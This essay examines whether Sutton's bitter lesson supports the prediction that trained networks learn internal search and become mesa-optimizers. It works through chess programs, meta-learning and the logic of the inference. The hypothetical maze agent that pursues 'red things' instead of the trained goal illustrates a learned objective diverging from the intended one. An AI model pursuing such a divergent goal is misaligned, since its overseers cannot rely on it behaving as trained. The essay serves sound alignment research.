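# Does the bitter lesson say anything about what neural networks learn? The objection that it concerns only designers' methods

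## Sutton's essay and the two levels of a trained system

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the domain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced its author, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, in 2025 as one of the founding fathers of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from reward. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, offered the claim as advice to fellow researchers and named search and learning as the two methods that benefit most from extra computation.

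Some people who worry about AI safety have since applied the lesson to what happens inside neural networks. They reason that if search keeps outperforming other methods, a network trained to be capable enough will probably learn to run a search of its own. Critics answer that Sutton wrote about the methods engineers choose, and that what a trained network does internally is a separate matter. The disagreement involves two programs that are easy to confuse, the one people write and the one training produces.

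### The claim and its history

Sutton attributes the lesson to the exponential fall in the cost of computation over decades, a trend Sutton calls a generalization of Moore's law. Most researchers nevertheless work as if their computing power were fixed. Under that constraint, adding domain knowledge is one of the few ways to get a better result, so a chess researcher writes in what strong players know about pawns and king safety, and the program improves. Then, in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it does better. Sutton says the two approaches need not conflict but do in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers grow attached to their own approach, and hand-written knowledge tends to complicate a program until extra computation no longer helps it much.

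Sutton draws his evidence from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Sutton writes that researchers who had spent years on the special structure of the game were "not good losers" and that they called the approach brute force and objected that people do not play chess that way. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into avoiding search, but programs succeeded when they searched at scale and used a value function (an estimate of how good a position is) learned by playing against themselves.

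The speech example goes back to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defense research agency. Some entrants built knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract into their programs. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them, and deep learning later went further in the same direction. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, generalized cylinders or other features that researchers had designed. Modern networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image, and a few assumptions about what can change in a picture without changing what it shows.

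Of these four histories, only the two about board games involve search, and in both, programmers wrote the search. In speech and vision, learning prevailed. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily". In his view, each produces better results with more computation, without anyone adding more knowledge, because a search can examine more positions and a learning program can train on more examples.

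Sutton's advice is about what researchers should "build in". He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers put knowledge into their agents, which helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from a rival approach that scales up search and learning. He closes by recommending that researchers build in only methods that can discover the world's complexity, since the contents of minds are too complex to write down.

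Readers have mostly taken the bitter lesson as a claim about engineering. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, a reply posted about a week later, summarized it as a view of the best way to build AI systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes it as a contrast between approaches that scale with computation and approaches that rest on domain knowledge. The paper adds that engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system can still gain from working on proteins alone. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) connects the essay with a looser popular slogan, "Scale Is All You Need", but Sutton compares kinds of method by how well they use computation and never writes that size is enough.

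### What engineers write and what training produces

A neural network begins as a formula with adjustable numbers. The form of the formula is the architecture, and the numbers are the parameters, loosely called the weights. Hanada's (2026) introductory lecture notes, *Deep Learning for Physicists*, start with a very small case, the perceptron. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight, adds the products and a third number, the bias, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With both weights set to 1 and the bias set to −1.5, the perceptron outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. With the bias changed to −0.5, the same code computes OR.

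That toy example shows the distinction that matters here, because the same human-written code carries out two different operations depending on the numbers inside it. Large networks stack huge numbers of such units in layers, usually with a smoother rule than the all-or-nothing threshold. Nobody could set their weights by hand, so training sets them.

The engineer picks a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and usually starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on some examples and calculates the loss. It then works out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

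θᵢ → θᵢ − ε · ∂J/∂θᵢ

Here θᵢ is one weight, J is the loss, and ε is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This method is called gradient descent, and Hanada compares it to finding low ground in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a short way and stopping it. For a small enough ε each step reduces the loss, though the ball may stop in a hollow that is not the lowest point. After many thousands or millions of steps the engineer stops training, and the weights stay fixed. Running the trained network on an input is called a forward pass. Each layer transforms the result of the one before, and the network produces an output after a fixed number of sequential steps.

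A trained system involves two algorithms, which Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, separates with the example of an AI that plays PacMan. The "inner" algorithm takes in pixels and produces moves. The "outer" algorithm is the learning procedure, which keeps editing the inner one so that it plays better. For chess programs, it helps to define the outer level a little more broadly than Byrnes does, as everything that people choose and write: the architecture, the training algorithm, and any search code that runs around the finished network. The inner level is the algorithm that the trained weights carry out when the network runs. Engineers can read the outer level line by line but may have no idea how the inner one works.

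The inner algorithm could in principle be a search. Hanada shows that perceptrons can form any logic circuit, so a large enough network can implement any program that runs on a computer, including a search program. This means that suitable weights exist, but it leaves open whether gradient descent ever finds them. A single forward pass also limits how many sequential steps such a search could take.

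### Mesa-optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard vocabulary for a search that training produces. It calls a system an optimizer if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches through possible weights and scores them by the loss. The paper calls gradient descent the base optimizer and the loss the base objective.

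A trained network may itself be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and they call the criterion it uses to select its outputs the mesa-objective. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hubinger explained that "mesa" is the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer is one level above the training process, and a mesa-optimizer is one level below it. The term refers to the whole network, insofar as it runs a search, and not to a second agent inside it. A mesa-optimizer's search is learned search, which arises in training, whereas the tree search in an ordinary chess program is built-in search, which engineers write.

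The definition depends on how a system works, so good results are not enough to satisfy it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any optimizing, by looking through possible shapes for one that worked. Similarly, training pushes image classifiers toward low error, but Hubinger and colleagues write that the classifiers generally do not perform any optimization when they run. As Hubinger told Filan, behavior on the training examples cannot distinguish a model that searches from one that reaches the same outputs through a collection of heuristics.

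Training also does not directly determine the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, but an agent with the objective "reach something red" would have earned the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, that agent would navigate skillfully to a red object instead of a door.

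A mesa-optimizer would matter for safety because programmers could unintentionally create a system that powerfully optimizes for some goal. Even where they accept that it optimizes, its goal could differ from the one they trained it for, and the difference might appear only in situations unlike its training.

### One game at both levels

Chess programs can have search at either level. Sutton's first example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, had almost no inner level. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built it, credit a chess search engine on a single chip, massive parallel computation, a strong emphasis on extending the search along selected lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. They built the search in, and Sutton himself says that learning did not play a big role. The evaluation function and the database also put a good deal of human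 chess knowledge into the machine. As a case for the bitter lesson, Deep Blue therefore shows what happened when designers relied much more on search than their rivals did, rather than what search does without knowledge.

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced twenty years later, has both levels. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how it was given no chess knowledge except the rules. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of the game's outcome. Engineers wrote the Monte Carlo tree search that uses this network. In each simulated line of play, the search favors moves that have had few visits so far, to which the network assigns high probability, and that have led to positions with high estimated value. The program then chooses its move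 according to how often the simulations visited each option.

The training loss links the two parts:

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the estimate *v* toward the game's result *z*. The second pulls the network's move probabilities toward **π**, the distribution of moves produced by the tree search, and the third discourages large weights. In effect, the network learns to predict in one pass what many simulations would produce. The target comes from a search, but the loss doesn't specify how the weights should compute it.

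With this combination, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then among the best conventional programs, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Tests of AlphaZero with and without tree search, reported in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), show how much the search adds. On the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, the version with 400 simulations per move reached 2470, and the network that supplies the move probabilities reached 1777 on its own. By the standard Elo formula, a player with that advantage can expect to score about 98 percent of the points.

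A third kind of player uses no tree search and picks each move in a single forward pass of a network. The clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's design. Its engineers normally run the network inside a tree search, but *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as playing at grandmaster level without one. Without the search, the network takes in a position and outputs a score for each move, and the only remaining code picks the move with the highest score.

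Some programs labeled "searchless" are more complicated than this. An often-cited example is the largest model that Ruoss and colleagues trained, which reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. The network scores each legal move in a separate pass, about thirty in a typical position, and ordinary code then picks the move with the best score. That loop is a very shallow built-in search that compares candidate moves without examining the opponent's replies. They also trained a version that outputs a move directly. In a comparison of small models, it solved 65.7 percent of chess puzzles, against 83.3 percent for the version that scores moves one at a time. They attribute the gap largely to data, since each position supplies one best move to copy but some thirty moves to score.

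The label "searchless", which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also uses for programs of this type, describes the outer level, meaning that no engineer wrote a tree search around the network. The weights might still carry out a search, or they might recognize a vast number of patterns and judge each move without following any line of play, or do some of both. Hubinger and colleagues guessed in 2019 that a plain network good enough at chess would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Ruoss and colleagues likewise allow that a network's layers may learn to carry out the repeated steps of a search, one after another. Neither a network's rating nor the absence of search code around it can show whether it has learned to search.

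## The case for carrying the lesson inside the network

Nobody seems to have published an argument that goes directly from Sutton's essay to mesa-optimizers. The direct inference is a reconstruction from arguments that different writers have made for somewhat different purposes. Some extend Sutton's history to the learning algorithm itself. Others treat training as a search through possible programs and ask what it is likely to find, or start from the fact that very simple architectures now do very complicated things.

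### From learned features to learned learning

The computer scientist Jeff Clune gives the fullest version of the historical argument in *AI-GAs* (2019). He describes how researchers first try to program a whole system by hand. When that proves too hard, they hand-code some of the parts and let an algorithm learn how to combine them. Eventually they have enough data and computation to let the algorithm learn everything, and the fully learned system often performs better and adapts more easily to new problems. In computer vision, the middle stage lasted until about 2012. Researchers designed detectors for edges and textures, and used learning only to combine their outputs. After that, networks learned the detectors too.

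So far this is close to Sutton's account. But Clune points out that people also design the architectures of these networks and the algorithms that train them. By 2019, automated searches had already found architectures that beat human designs on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Clune expects the other hand-designed parts to follow, and writes that if the lesson of history is to learn as much as possible, "that lesson should apply to the learning algorithms themselves." This is usually called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Clune's long-term goal is an "AI-generating algorithm" that would learn its own architecture, learning algorithm and training tasks on the way to general AI. Clune cites Sutton in support of one point, that simple algorithms able to use massive computation tend to win in the long run. Clune is quite uncertain whether this route will reach general AI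 first.

Some of what Clune predicts would leave the inner level unchanged. An architecture search produces a design that engineers then train in the usual way, and the design does not determine what algorithm the weights will carry out. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) later applies the historical argument to agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and give it prompts and tools. Its algorithm invents agents that greatly outperformed hand-made ones in coding, science and mathematics, but they are still code that runs around a network, so they also leave the inner level unchanged.

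Clune also describes a kind of meta-learning that happens inside the network. Researchers train a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, on many related tasks that each require some learning. While the network works on a new task, its weights stay fixed. It stores what it learns about the task in its activations, which are temporary numbers, and the weights determine how it uses them. According to Clune, such networks have learned on simple problems when to explore and when to stick with what works. They also seem to plan using an internal model of the world, though Clune concedes that the tests for this are imperfect. Clune lists planning algorithms among the components that meta-learning might discover, so learned search is at least possible.

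Jacob Cannell's 2021 post *DL [deep learning] towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* makes a bolder forecast and invokes the bitter lesson by name. Cannell argues that people keep making their architectures more complicated until a simpler, more general one displaces them, as the transformer did in language processing. Each time, machines take over some of the optimizing that people used to do. In 2021 people still designed the architecture and the version of gradient descent, but Cannell predicted that during the 2020s "internal meta-optimization will take over." Eventually, models would reconfigure their own architecture and learning algorithms as their data and computing power changed. Future systems might discard human-made learning algorithms just as AlphaGo Zero discarded human strategy and learned Go from scratch. Cannell called this quite possible, not inevitable,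 and said in the replies that the post explored something of a worst case.

This argument's main strength is that it treats the boundary between the two levels as movable. Researchers once wrote edge detectors by hand, at the outer level, but in modern vision networks the edge detectors are in the weights, at the inner level. Sutton's history of what researchers chose to build is therefore also a history of work moving from the outer level to the inner one, and anyone who expects that shift to continue is predicting what weights will do. Cannell goes further and applies the term "base optimizer" to the entire technological research economy, whereas Hubinger and colleagues apply it to gradient descent. On Cannell's view, the engineers' code and the trained weights are both products of one larger process.

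One sentence in Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* could be read as extending the lesson to what happens inside the network: "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run." A hand-written planner could count as one more theory of how we think. But Sutton lists search among the methods that researchers should use, so the sentence is very unlikely to be a warning against writing search code.

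However, the historical argument only helps predict which jobs training will take over, and leaves open how the network will do them. When training took over the design of visual features, it produced detectors that work in a single pass, without searching for the right feature while the network runs. A network that replaces a hand-written chess search might likewise learn to recognize good moves without searching. AlphaZero's network could do this, even though it was trained on the results of a search.

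It is also possible to accept the historical argument and doubt that gradient descent can complete it. Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, cites Sutton to dismiss hand-made strategies for varying a network's weights and concludes that "the only path forward is meta-learning." But Yom thinks gradients are a poor guide to processes that unfold over a long time. The effect of a small early change is multiplied at every later step, so after *t* steps it has grown or shrunk roughly in proportion to

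e^(λt)

where λ is positive if small differences grow and negative if they fade. Over a long enough stretch, the gradient either explodes or vanishes. Yom therefore proposes a system that generates variations of itself, runs each one for a while and keeps the best. Yom adds that search, in particular, involves a kind of randomness that only trial and error can capture. If that is right, the bitter lesson could apply to learning algorithms and ordinary training would still fail to produce learned search. The difficulty is much less serious for a search short enough to fit into a few dozen layers, which is the kind that people look for in chess networks.

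### Training as a search through programs

A second argument gives a more direct reason to expect search. The Cold Takes blog post *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard* uses tic-tac-toe to explain machine learning. A programmer who does not know how to win can still write a template for a strategy that takes the moves so far and returns a legal next move. A computer can then fill in the template in every possible way, play the resulting strategies against one another and keep the one that wins most often. In a neural network, the template is the architecture, and gradient descent fills it in without trying every possibility.

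In a separate comment, Cannell argued that modern machine learning is increasingly a general search over circuits, which amount to programs. Those circuits include general search algorithms, which are often useful, so Cannell considers it "nearly tautological" that sufficiently trained systems will contain general search. This argument requires only the premise that training can find a very wide range of programs and favors useful ones, so it does not depend on Sutton's account of AI's history.

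Both halves of that premise have some support. Clune notes that a recurrent network can in principle run any program. A language model can also take more steps than a single forward pass allows by writing out a chain of thought, the text it produces before its answer. As for usefulness, AlphaZero plays far better with its tree search than without it.

Still, "nearly tautological" is too strong. The same space of circuits also contains lookup tables, collections of rules of thumb, and mixtures of these with search, and many of them are useful too. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand possible positions, so the winning program in the tournament might store a good reply to each one, in which case a search would have found a program that does not itself search. Chess has far too many positions to memorize, but a program could still rely on a large body of general patterns. Gradient descent also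 has to reach a program through many small changes, and the loss does not directly favor a half-formed search that does not yet improve the output.

The word "sufficiently" also makes the prediction hard to test. Cannell does not say in the comment how much training is enough, so if researchers found no search in a network, Cannell could answer that the network needed more training.

### Complex behavior from simple architectures

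The third argument starts from how little engineers now have to specify. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, discusses GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released that year. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in a simple, repetitive architecture, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text. Yet it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Gwern takes this as support for the bitter lesson and expects larger networks and harder training data to bring out more such abilities.

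Gwern argues that a large network contains a huge number of smaller candidate models, and that training gradually changes which of them dominate. With addition, for example, memorizing sums works well at first, and a network can probably store tens of thousands of them in the space that a general method would take up. But text from the internet contains far more sums than that, so the memorizing model either makes mistakes or becomes too big. Eventually the simplest model that predicts the sums correctly is one that adds. Gwern applies the same reasoning to learning itself. Given enough kinds of tasks, a general procedure for learning them becomes simpler than a collection of separate solutions.

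An appendix to the essay extends this to goals. People often predict a system by treating it as if it were trying to maximize or minimize something, as when they work out a river's course from the fact that water runs downhill. Gwern suggests that a network trained on enough different problems might learn this one method instead of a "bag of tricks", and that it could then reason about goals even if its training data contained no people or other agents.

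Search is an obvious candidate for a compact general method. A short program that contains the rules of chess and a tree search can choose a reasonable move in a position no one has seen. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how a mesa-optimizer can have very low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given result) and still behave in arbitrarily complex ways. Hubinger and colleagues also argue, without relying on Sutton's essay, that search can compress a complicated set of behaviors.

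A simple architecture does not imply a simple trained network. The code that defines GPT-3 is short, but training filled its 175 billion weights with information from an enormous amount of text. Those weights could hold a vast collection of special cases.

AlphaZero shows that a trained network can have a short description even if it hasn't learned a general procedure. It started from the rules alone, so a short training program can reproduce its weights, apart from the random numbers used in training. The trained network therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity even if it consists of a huge number of chess heuristics. The compact general procedure behind its play may be the training algorithm, including the tree search that engineers wrote, with no further search in the weights.

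The argument from simple architectures to learned search also needs the premise that training itself favors compact inner algorithms. Gwern's account of addition gives a reason to think it sometimes does. But Gwern also says that a network that only has to model Pluto's orbit would gain nothing from a general method, and that it is an empirical question how many datasets, and how varied, would be needed before one appeared.

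One of Gwern's examples is mistaken. Gwern credits MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, with learning tree search implicitly, but MuZero's engineers built in the tree search, as they had for AlphaZero. MuZero learned a model of the game for that search to use.

### The inference in numbered premises

Combined, these arguments give the following case for mesa-optimizers:

1. **Outer level.** General methods that use growing computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and search and learning benefit most from extra computation.
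2. **From the outer level to the inner.** Training keeps taking over work that engineers used to do by hand, and it will take over the design of planning and learning procedures too.
3. **Inner level.** The weights of a large enough network can carry out a general search, and gradient descent can find such weights.
4. **Bridge premise, linking the levels.** Training selects among inner algorithms by a standard on which search wins.
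5. **Inner level, conclusion.** Sufficiently capable networks will therefore contain learned search, and those that choose their outputs by it will be mesa-optimizers.

Sutton's essay asserts only the first of these. Clune, Cannell's post and Yom extend it to learning algorithms, and predict systems that learn to learn better or redesign how they learn. The writers who argue for mesa-optimizers give other reasons. Hubinger and colleagues argue that search is simple and generalizes well, and *Institutional AI* adds that some tasks require planning. Hanada observes that a model facing varied inputs may do better to plan an answer than to memorize one for each situation, and that this could happen even in a model trained only to predict text. Gwern comes closest to joining the two groups, in an essay that both invokes the bitter lesson and predicts that goal-directed reasoning will emerge at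 scale.

A network can learn how to learn without searching over plans. For example, a network playing a row of slot machines with unknown odds could keep choosing whichever machine has paid best recently and occasionally try another at random. Its results would improve with experience while its weights stayed fixed, but it would never compare possible plans. The DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, whom Gwern quotes, has said of learned learning that "you can't stop it" once a system with memory trains by reinforcement on a series of related tasks. Two commenters on the 2020 post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* agreed that this was not new evidence for mesa-optimization.

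Hubinger was similarly cautious in the interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). Asked for existing examples, Hubinger mentioned RL², an OpenAI project in which a system trained on many environments learned to do reinforcement learning in each new one. RL² seemed the closest match, but nobody could tell from its internals whether it was searching. Hubinger guessed that most systems of the time were not mesa-optimizers, and that even OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, was probably mostly a collection of heuristics.

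The argument therefore depends mostly on the bridge premise. Its best defense starts with gradient descent, which favors whatever lowers the loss. Where situations are too varied to memorize and rules of thumb often fail, a network that searches should make fewer errors. In Sutton's history, search won because computation kept growing, and something similar has happened inside networks. Larger models can do more work in each forward pass, and a chain of thought gives them many passes to spend on one problem. A search that once required too much computation for a network to run could become feasible. Even *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, which rejects the premise as a general rule, makes an exception for tasks such as randomized mazes. These tasks have few regularities to exploit, so a network has no shortcut that would take much less computation than searching.

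## The objection, and what kind of mistake it alleges

The objection is that Sutton compared methods that researchers write, and such a comparison cannot show which algorithm a network will learn in training. Every winning method in Sutton's history is a program that people chose to build. An engineer who writes a general architecture, a learning rule and perhaps a tree search has followed Sutton's advice completely, whether the trained weights end up holding a search, a huge collection of rules of thumb, or something nobody has a name for.

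The objection is only to inferring from the history of AI research that mesa-optimizers are likely. Someone can raise it and still think they are likely for other reasons.

Sutton's later remarks fit this reading. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called the lesson "really all about focusing on algorithms" and added that researchers do need fancy algorithms, provided those scale with computation. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton used the MIT lecture to repeat the warning against building in knowledge. Sutton also told the audience to be proud of what their agents can do by themselves at runtime, and called this "a somewhat stronger statement". So Sutton has a view about what should happen inside a running agent, but presents it as an addition to the lesson.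 That view concerns agents that keep learning after deployment, and does not address whether fixed weights will contain a search.

Sutton's own agent design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), has planning built in. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* lists planning as the last of five steps by which the agent builds abstractions. The agent learns the model it plans with, but the designers specify that it will plan.

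Other readers who dispute the lesson's meaning also stay at the outer level. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* separates a "soft" reading, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all anyone needs. It argues that Sutton meant the knowledge of the people building the system, which leaves a loophole for the human knowledge in a language model's training text. Brooks complains that people still design the network and the training regime, so their ingenuity has only moved there. Both could be right without showing what algorithm the weights carry out.

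### Gwern and Byrnes on how to read Sutton

The nearest published source for the objection is a 2021 exchange in the comments on Byrnes's post *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes argued that people would probably design AGI's learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes thought it unlikely that an automated search would produce the algorithm, much as evolution produced the brain, and leave the programmers with no idea how it worked.

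Gwern called the post "generally devoid of any grappling with the Bitter Lesson" and listed research on automated searches for better learning algorithms. Byrnes saw no conflict. On Byrnes's reading, Sutton warns programmers against coding particular facts about the world, such as that tires are black or that the queen is a valuable chess piece, and wants them to write algorithms that learn such facts from data. "Every positive example in Bitter Lesson is a human-written learning algorithm," Byrnes wrote, and then asked about the transformer, which people invented in 2017 and most researchers regard as a model of progress. If the lesson told people to stop designing learning algorithms, the transformer would count as a step in the wrong direction, like another hand-made formula for evaluating chess positions.

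Byrnes's sentence is not quite accurate, because Deep Blue is one of Sutton's positive examples and used little learning. But people wrote Deep Blue's search too, so Byrnes's point still holds.

Gwern and Byrnes were arguing about how people will find AGI's learning algorithm, not about whether an ordinary chess network or language model will learn to search. The topics overlap because one of Byrnes's examples of the unlikely scenario is an inner algorithm that runs a tree search without the programmers knowing. But Byrnes's case against that scenario rests on practical points, such as how few bits of design information an automated search can supply, and not on any reading of Sutton. Byrnes also expected very difficult inner alignment problems (mismatches between the goal that training rewards and the goal the system ends up with) however AGI arrives. Using the reply to Gwern as an argument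 against mesa-optimizers therefore requires a further inference.

*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia, discusses both the bitter lesson and inner optimizers. Doomimir says AI has advanced through generic optimization and more computing power, so gradient descent now does all the detailed engineering, and that this is what Sutton calls the bitter lesson. Simplicia answers that this reading isn't quite correct. Sutton recommends general methods over hand-coded knowledge, but people can understand a general method perfectly well, such as the search in a chess program. Doomimir then asks what program the gradient updates are building inside the network, and Simplicia can only say, uncomfortably, that people are working on it.

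Each of them is right about one level. People understand gradient descent, but they understand much less about what it produces. Doomimir's later argument about inner optimizers is based on human evolution and makes no further use of Sutton.

### Is it a category mistake?

"Category error" is the harshest name for the alleged confusion. The idea comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and museum, then asks where the University is. The visitor mistakenly treats the University as one more such institution, when it is the way those institutions are organized.

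The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Category Mistakes* (Magidor, 2025) gives examples such as "The number two is blue" and "The theory of relativity is eating breakfast". These sentences are odd in a different way from "2 + 2 = 5", which is simply false.

The claim "This chess network searches through possible moves" isn't odd in that way. It may be false of a particular network, but people can disagree about it and test it with experiments. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by the algorithm a system physically implements, and a network's weights implement algorithms. They also describe an agent, TreeQN, whose network performs a tree search over its own internal representation of the game as one step in evaluating an action. TreeQN's designers built in the search, so it wasn't learned, but the example shows that a network's computation can literally include a search.

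In another of the encyclopedia's examples, some philosophers argue that a statue must be a different thing from the lump of clay it consists of, because the statue is Romanesque and the lump is not. The objector might say that "general method" likewise applies to an engineer's code but not to weights. The cases differ because a lump of clay as such has no artistic style, whereas an algorithm is a procedure, and the same procedure can run from source code or from suitable weights.

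Some related errors are real category mistakes. Someone who traced every computation in a network and then asked where the mesa-optimizer was would repeat the visitor's error, because the term refers to the network itself, insofar as it searches. It would also be a category mistake to suppose that weights could be bad losers, as Sutton says the chess researchers were. He explains the researchers' long resistance to search partly by their pride and disappointment, which have no counterpart inside a network.

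The direct inference doesn't need anything of that kind. Its conclusion is meaningful and could be true, so "category error" is too strong, at least in Ryle's sense. People who use the phrase loosely, for any confusion of levels, may have a good point, though the phrase overstates it.

### Changing the meaning of "search" and "method"

An argument equivocates when it uses a word in one sense in a premise and in another sense in the conclusion. It is easy to equivocate on "search", partly because Sutton uses the word for several things. In the chess example, it means examining possible lines of play. In the vision example, "searching for edges" describes early programs, whose approach lost out. Near the end, Sutton writes that the search for good approximations "should be by our methods, not by us", and this sense includes training.

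Training searches through possible weights. Inferring from its success that the trained network will search through possible moves would equivocate on the word "search". The version of the argument that starts from Deep Blue avoids this mistake, because a chess program and a mesa-optimizer both search by comparing possible actions by some standard.

People who agree that they are discussing learned search may still mean different things by "search". *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses the word for a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best. In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses it for general problem solving, meaning anything that can take a problem from a broad class and return a good plan. The post's author replies that a person working on a hard problem may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, whereas standard search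 algorithms often evaluate millions. Human reasoning is therefore "not very search-like" if judged by how many candidates it evaluates, though it is a central case of search in Wentworth's sense.

Sutton's board-game examples involve searches on a massive scale. Deep Blue's victory is therefore little evidence for the value of a procedure that considers a dozen possibilities and otherwise relies on abstraction and analogy. If "search" is defined broadly enough to include that procedure, neural networks are more likely to learn search, but the history of computer chess supports that claim less directly.

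The word "method" is harder to apply inside a network than "search". Sutton's history compares general methods with hand-written human knowledge, but inside a network, search competes with heuristics that training found. These may resemble a grandmaster's rules of thumb, but researchers didn't write them and don't have to maintain them. Both the heuristics and a learned search that competes with them come from learning, which is one of the two methods Sutton recommends.

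A defender can remove the ambiguity by letting "method" cover any algorithm, wherever it came from. The lesson then becomes that search eventually beats every kind of heuristic, including those that gradient descent has tuned on millions of examples. But the inference now starts from a claim that Sutton never made and that the four histories do not support.

### From the process to the product

The best diagnosis is that the inference moves from a fact about how people make a system to a fact about the system. Its general form is:

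*A method with a certain property succeeded in building this system, so the system has that property too.*

Sutton's own vision example shows that this form of argument is invalid. The method that replaced hand-designed edge detectors learns, but an ordinary image classifier it produces does not learn while it runs. The method is also general, since the same training code can work on photographs of dogs or scans of tumors, but a classifier trained on dogs is useless for finding tumors.

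The classifier doesn't seem to search either. Byrnes describes one that turns pixel values into a high score for "tench", a kind of fish, by repeatedly multiplying and adding, and can do so thousands of times a second. Nobody can fully explain what such a network computes, so we can't be sure that it never compares candidates. But the success of the training method is no reason to think it compares them.

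A defender may reply that labeling pictures is an unfair test, since a classifier has no moves to plan. The reply is reasonable, but it gives up the general inference directly from a successful method to the resulting system, because the prediction now depends on what the task requires.

Evolution also shows that knowing the process is not enough to predict what it produces. Hubinger and colleagues, who use evolution as their main analogy for training, point out that most organisms, such as plants, only follow heuristics that evolution selected in advance. Humans also plan, though the same process produced them, so predicting whether a new species would plan requires knowing about its body, its surroundings and the problems it faces.

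### The premise that Sutton does not supply

The obvious way to repair the argument is to add the bridge premise that training selects inner algorithms by a standard that favors search. The conclusion then follows from this premise and the others.

But the conclusion would still follow without the bitter lesson. If we already knew that training favors search, the example of Deep Blue would add no support. The lesson could help only by supporting the bridge premise, which it could do if gradient descent selected inner algorithms roughly as researchers have selected methods.

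The two kinds of selection differ most in how much computation they allow. Researchers choose among methods over decades while computing becomes cheaper, and Sutton's explanation of why search wins depends on that fall in cost. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose architecture fixes how much computation it can do in one forward pass. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* gives the example of a network with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 million multiplications and additions per step, or 5 billion in all.

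Suppose a chess network had that budget of 5 billion operations. A built-in search with 400 simulations per move, like the one in the AlphaZero comparison, would run the network about 400 times, using about 2 trillion operations. A learned search has to fit inside the original 5 billion. Examining 400 positions would use all of them and leave only 12.5 million for each position, an eighth of what the network uses in a single step. A learned search could examine far fewer positions, but the network could have used those operations to judge the current position better.

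Sutton concedes that domain knowledge is one of the few ways to improve when computation is fixed. Computation is fixed within a single forward pass, where the counterpart of human knowledge would be whatever knowledge training has stored in the weights. Sutton's reasoning therefore gives search no particular advantage within a forward pass, where the bridge premise requires one.

The fixed budget matters less across generations of models, and even less when a language model writes a chain of thought. These are the defender's best cases. But a larger budget also leaves room for more and better heuristics, so the defender needs a further argument that search would make better use of the extra computation.

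Researchers and gradient descent also work on different time horizons. In Sutton's story, researchers go wrong by choosing improvements that help now but lead to a plateau later. Each step of gradient descent is a short-term improvement of this kind. A researcher can spend five years on a search program that plays badly at first, expecting faster computers by the time it is ready. Gradient descent doesn't select steps for a later payoff, so the success of patient researchers is poor evidence that it will produce a network that searches.

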